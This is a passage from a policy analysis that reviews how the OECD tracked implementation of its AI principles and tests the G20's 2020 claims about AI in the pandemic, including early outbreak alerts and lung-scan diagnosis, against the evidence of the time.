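After 2020 the OECD continued collecting national policies through its observatory. Twice a year it invites contact points in each participating jurisdiction to report what is new, including details such as budgets and target groups. The records are more systematic than the answers to the Saudi questionnaire, but the information still comes from the governments themselves.

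The first full review, *State of Implementation of the OECD AI Principles* (Galindo-Romero, Perset and Nishigata, 2021), appeared in June 2021. It drew on a database of policies from more than 60 countries and on 24 case studies that experts had discussed in online meetings, but covered only the five recommendations to governments. The OECD's follow-up, based on policies reported by May 2023, gave examples for all ten principles.

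By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of the 46 countries that had signed up to the OECD recommendation, 41 had a national AI strategy. In 2017 only a few countries anywhere had one. The OECD could also fill some of the gaps from 2020 with a Spanish agency for supervising AI and a Dutch unit for overseeing algorithms, both listed under accountability, and laws on self-driving cars in several countries, listed under robustness.

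Evaluation had advanced much less. The OECD described mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating national strategies as "still rare", four years after it had advised governments to plan for them. Some governments also told the OECD that they struggled to turn the values-based principles into practical measures because the principles were so general.

The OECD nevertheless found "progress" on one principle after another. Its evidence was mostly lists of initiatives, and the number of initiatives would have kept rising even if many of them had failed.

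Indexes that turn such information into scores can have the same problem. Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that existing AI readiness indexes reward countries for formal strategies and patents but overlook practical uses of the technology. He finds that this particularly disadvantages Latin America and the Caribbean.

The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 to track how governments are carrying out its recommendation. The index has one component for each of the five policy recommendations and no separate component for any of the five values. The OECD cautions that the index is neither a ranking of countries nor an absolute measure of implementation. It also advises care in comparing years, since the indicators may change.

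The index so far covers only OECD members, which leaves out eight of the nineteen countries in the G20 of 2020: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. As comparable data become available, the OECD plans to add other countries that have signed up to its recommendation, which would bring in Argentina and Brazil first.

A wider OECD review of digital government in 2026 found that countries tended to do better at setting strategy than at implementing and monitoring it, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. The OECD has also launched an AI Policy Toolkit for governments that have adopted principles but find them hard to apply. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* reports that the toolkit combines real examples with guidance on implementation and policy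 options for different national contexts.

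## AI in the pandemic: the G20's claims and the later evidence

The G20's digital ministers met by video on 30 April 2020 and issued an emergency text, the *COVID-19 Response Statement* (2020). Its seven points cover subjects from broadband to online scams, and two of them mention AI.

In the point on data, ministers said data and AI could "accelerate pattern recognition". They encouraged countries to pool and share non-personal information that could help track the disease and prevent its spread. They also called for ethical, transparent and secure handling of COVID-19 data, and acknowledged a need to address potential biases in data and algorithms.

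The OECD's *Trustworthy AI in Health* (2020), a background paper for the Digital Economy Task Force, gives an American example of such a bias. An algorithm for finding patients with complex needs used health spending to measure how ill people were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the algorithm rated the Black patients as healthier.

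In the point on health research, ministers hoped that digital technologies, including AI, might speed up the development of diagnostics, treatments and vaccines, and help with diagnosing patients, monitoring them remotely and running hospitals. They welcomed more investment in AI research. Their firmest promise was to use "all digital means at our disposal" in developing and deploying drugs and vaccines, which covers digital technology in general, not only AI.

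The encouragement to share data covered only non-personal information, such as counts of cases and hospital beds. But a tool that diagnoses or monitors patients usually has to learn from individual medical records. For these tools, ministers offered only a general statement that research and deployment should respect privacy. They also said both should be "evidence-based", which is a fair standard for judging the G20's later claims about AI.

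### The AI Dialogue

The Saudi presidency's AI Dialogue consisted of an event on 1 June, "Trustworthy AI in Pandemic Response", and two short questionnaires in which task force members described AI in health and in education. The OECD wrote three background papers for the Dialogue and used some of the health examples in its report on national policies.

Saudi Gazette's *G20 discusses long-term vision for digital economy* (2020) reported that experts from the public sector, companies and universities at the June event discussed the best role for governments and whether AI should stay on the G20's agenda in the long term. A panelist's laboratory, ROC HCI at the University of Rochester, wrote afterward that the G20 AI Principles were "by necessity broad in tone and lacking in regulatory specifics".

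The official account of both parts is the three-page G20 *Summary of Discussions from the G20 AI Dialogue in 2020* (2020). The *Summary* described everyday use of AI in health care as "extremely limited" but identified possible uses in almost every area of the field, including reading scans, planning surgery, finding new antibiotics and sending bills. In education, it described software that adapts lessons to each student and systems that warn schools which children may drop out.

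For the pandemic they listed five groups of uses:

- understanding the virus and speeding up research on treatments;
- detecting and diagnosing the disease and predicting its course;
- slowing its spread through surveillance and contact tracing;
- giving people personalized information and learning;
- monitoring the recovery and improving early warnings.

The list closely follows one in the OECD's *Using artificial intelligence to help combat COVID-19*, but the drafters left out some of the OECD's cautions. The OECD wrote that AI was "not a silver bullet", that critics had questioned some diagnostic claims, and that some chatbots gave different answers to questions about symptoms. The drafters also borrowed the OECD health paper's observation that AI tools may match or beat average clinicians at some tasks, but dropped the qualification "in the research setting". The same paper cited a review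 of dozens of studies in which AI seemed to beat radiologists, but only a handful of those studies had tested the AI on a different population from the one used to develop it.

The summary also has a section on challenges, which begins with privacy. Developers want detailed personal data, but patients and students may not trust whoever holds it. Hospitals also record data differently, and large, carefully checked datasets may not exist in a fast-moving crisis. People's behavior may also have changed since the data was collected.

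Clinicians might mistakenly refuse to use a model because they could not see its reasoning, or accept its output without checking it for errors or bias. Participants also observed that there was little evidence about whether many AI tools worked, especially in pandemics.

The summary ends with seven roles that participants suggested for governments, though no government promised to take them on. Most are general, such as promoting dialogue, encouraging innovation and opening up government data. Two deal more directly with the emergency. One is to make trade-offs clearer when developers under pressure put one principle ahead of another. The other is to do more to monitor AI tools and assess their impact, "especially those rolled out at speed in crises". For example, a health ministry could compare a scan-reading tool's results with laboratory tests before buying it for more hospitals.

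### The Civil 20's objections

Amnesty International and other large rights groups stayed out of the Civil 20 (C20) that year, but the remaining groups raised sharp objections at the June event. Rachael Hore, of the advocacy group RESULTS UK, spoke for the C20. She accepted that AI could help with the health response but raised five problems for governments to deal with first.

She argued first that AI cannot replace investment in health systems. Phone apps that record who has been near whom, for instance, help only if most of the population uses them and the country also has testing, health workers and people to trace contacts by hand. A government that relied on apps alone would miss many elderly and poor people, who are less likely to have a suitable phone.

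Hore also argued that governments must not use the pandemic to expand surveillance, and that laws and oversight should strictly limit how they use tracking data. She warned that leaks and misuse of health data lead to stigma, as with HIV, and that people then avoid the health services they need. Many countries had no adequate data protection law to stop governments or companies from using the data for other purposes. People in poorer countries have often supplied the samples for clinical trials and then been unable to afford the resulting medicine, and Hore did not want AI to repeat this.

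The drafters of the official summary took up some of this, though other participants may have raised the same points.

| Civil 20's request | Treatment in the official summary |
|---|---|
| Do not substitute AI for investment in health systems | Missing, though digital divides and countries' unequal readiness appear |
| Do not expand state surveillance | Missing; surveillance appears only as a use of AI |
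| Protect marginalized groups | Partial: biased and unrepresentative data, but not stigma or voluntary use |
| Limit the reuse of data by law | Partial: concerns about privacy and commercial use, but no legal limits |
| Make tools affordable for the people who supply the data | Missing |
| Have enforceable safeguards before introducing AI | Missing; monitoring and impact assessment instead |

Lack of space could explain some of the gaps in a three-page document, but it is a poor explanation for the silence on state surveillance, since the drafters found room to list surveillance as a use. The OECD had also warned, in its brief on COVID-19, that governments or others could reuse personal data from temporary monitoring in ways that infringe people's rights.

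The disagreement over timing is probably the most important one. The Civil 20 wanted laws and independent oversight in place before governments used AI, while the summary favors checking tools that are already in use. There is a good case for checking later in an emergency, because hospitals may fill before a parliament can pass a law. But a later assessment cannot undo a leak of medical records, and a government may be reluctant to give up a tracking system. Later checks would probably be enough for a tool that schedules hospital cleaning, but the Civil 20 had the better argument for tools that track people's movements.

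### Did AI spot the virus first?

The G20 said that AI algorithms contributed to the automated warning systems that "first spotted SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. These systems search news reports and social media for signs of disease, so they can find an outbreak only after somebody has written about it.

Doctors in Wuhan had identified cases of unexplained pneumonia by late December 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). On 30 December the city's health commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and the notices leaked online. Doctors, including Li Wenliang, were also discussing the cases in chat groups.

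AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* reports that, outside China, automated systems flagged the outbreak slightly before human experts did. HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert at 11:12 p.m. local time on 30 December. HealthMap rated the event's seriousness at only 3 out of 5, and its researchers took days to recognize the alert's importance. ProMED, a network run by human experts, published a more detailed report about half an hour after the alert. One of its editors, Marjorie Pollack, had started working on that report four hours before the HealthMap alert, after a contact emailed her a Chinese social media post.

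*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) puts the systems in the opposite order. It dates the first relevant news item in ProMED to 30 December, and those in HealthMap and PADI-web, a French system for animal diseases, to 31 December, the day Wuhan officials first announced the outbreak. Time zones may explain part of the conflict, since 11:12 p.m. on 30 December in Boston was already past noon on 31 December in Wuhan.

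The best-known version of the story concerns BlueDot, a Canadian company. The OECD's health paper said BlueDot warned its clients a week before the World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued alerts. *Artificial intelligence for coordinating vaccine design, antiviral discovery, and real-world monitoring*, a more recent review, gives much the same account. But Fortune (2020) reported that HealthMap's alert came a day before BlueDot's. The OECD also wrote that BlueDot had found information about 27 people with pneumonia. Wuhan officials announced the same number on 31 December, so BlueDot's system may well have been reading that announcement or news based on it.

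WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, when its headquarters saw a ProMED post and told its China office to ask the government for confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service. The China office had also found the Wuhan commission's statement online that day, according to an AFP report in Dawn. WHO made its first public statement on 4 January.

The G20's claim is therefore defensible only in a limited sense. An automated system may have sent the first public alert outside China, but people had already found the outbreak, and other people had to work out that the alert was important. In NDTV's *Artificial intelligence may be pandemic lifesaver one day*, Clark Freifeld, a computer scientist working with HealthMap, called it an open question whether AI could have sped up the response.

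### Was AI finding cases on lung scans?

The drafters also wrote that deep learning tools were "helping overwhelmed health care providers identify cases" from scans of patients' lungs. These models train on scans that people have labeled, and learn patterns that distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia or healthy lungs. The Civil 20 was hopeful about this use too, and suggested that AI reading of chest X-rays could also find tuberculosis.

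Researchers were already publishing reasons for doubt. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) started searching for studies in March 2020 for their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, and updated it as new studies appeared. They assessed each model's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study had distorted its results. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) covered only models that used chest X-rays and CT scans.

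| Review | Searched up to | Initial results | Assessed in detail | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynants and colleagues, first update | 7 April 2020 | 4,909 titles | 66 models, 34 of them for diagnosis from images | All at high or unclear risk of bias; none recommended for use |
| Roberts and colleagues | 3 October 2020 | 2,212 studies | 62 studies | None of potential clinical use |
| Wynants and colleagues, final version | 17 February 2021 | 126,978 titles | 606 models for predicting risk or the course of illness, including retests | 29 at low risk of bias (5%) |

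Of the 2,212 studies that Roberts and colleagues found, 415 looked relevant at first. Further screening excluded most of these, often because they did not report how the model was built or chosen. The 62 remaining studies were better documented, so the score of zero is especially discouraging.

In an earlier version of the review, which covered 61 studies, Roberts and colleagues judged 45 to have a high risk of bias in their choice of patients. Several used scans of children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis* pointed out that a model could then score well by telling children from adults, without learning anything about the disease.

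Public image collections caused further problems. Anyone could contribute to some of them, so researchers could not be sure that a patient labeled as having COVID-19 really had it. Some collections also contained copies of images from others. One research team believed it had tested its model on independent data, but the test collection included the images it had used for training.

Of 37 deep learning studies, 29 included no test on data from another source, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform in another hospital. Only 13 of the 61 studies came with published code that other researchers could use to check the work.

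The final review by Wynants and colleagues suggests how much such testing can matter. They reported the C index, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Among studies at low risk of bias, new models scored 0.77 to 0.93 in their developers' own tests, while models tested on independent data scored 0.56 to 0.78. The two groups contain different models, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far scores fall. The review also includes simple scoring systems that few people would call AI, and it no longer assessed tools for diagnosis because ordinary COVID-19 tests had become widely available. A few models performed adequately, including the British QCovid models and the ISARIC4C deterioration model.

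A hospital could still have benefited from a scan-reading tool in 2020. The reviews cover published studies, and a hospital could have used a commercial product that nobody had written up. A high risk of bias also means that a model's results are unreliable, not that the model fails. But the claim was premature by the ministers' own "evidence-based" standard, because the drafters presented the benefit as a fact without citing evidence, and the best reviews of the time found none that would justify clinical use.

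The findings date from the first year or so of the pandemic and are a poor guide to medical AI today. Researchers have since run stronger trials of AI in medical imaging, such as a Swedish mammography trial published in January 2026.

### What reached the leaders

In the Leaders' Declaration of November 2020, the leaders mentioned neither the AI Dialogue nor any medical use of AI. At the start of paragraph 19, they credited connectivity, digital technologies and policies in general with strengthening the response to the pandemic. This broad wording avoided the two weak claims about AI, but the leaders also left out the Dialogue's proposal to assess the tools that governments had introduced in a hurry.
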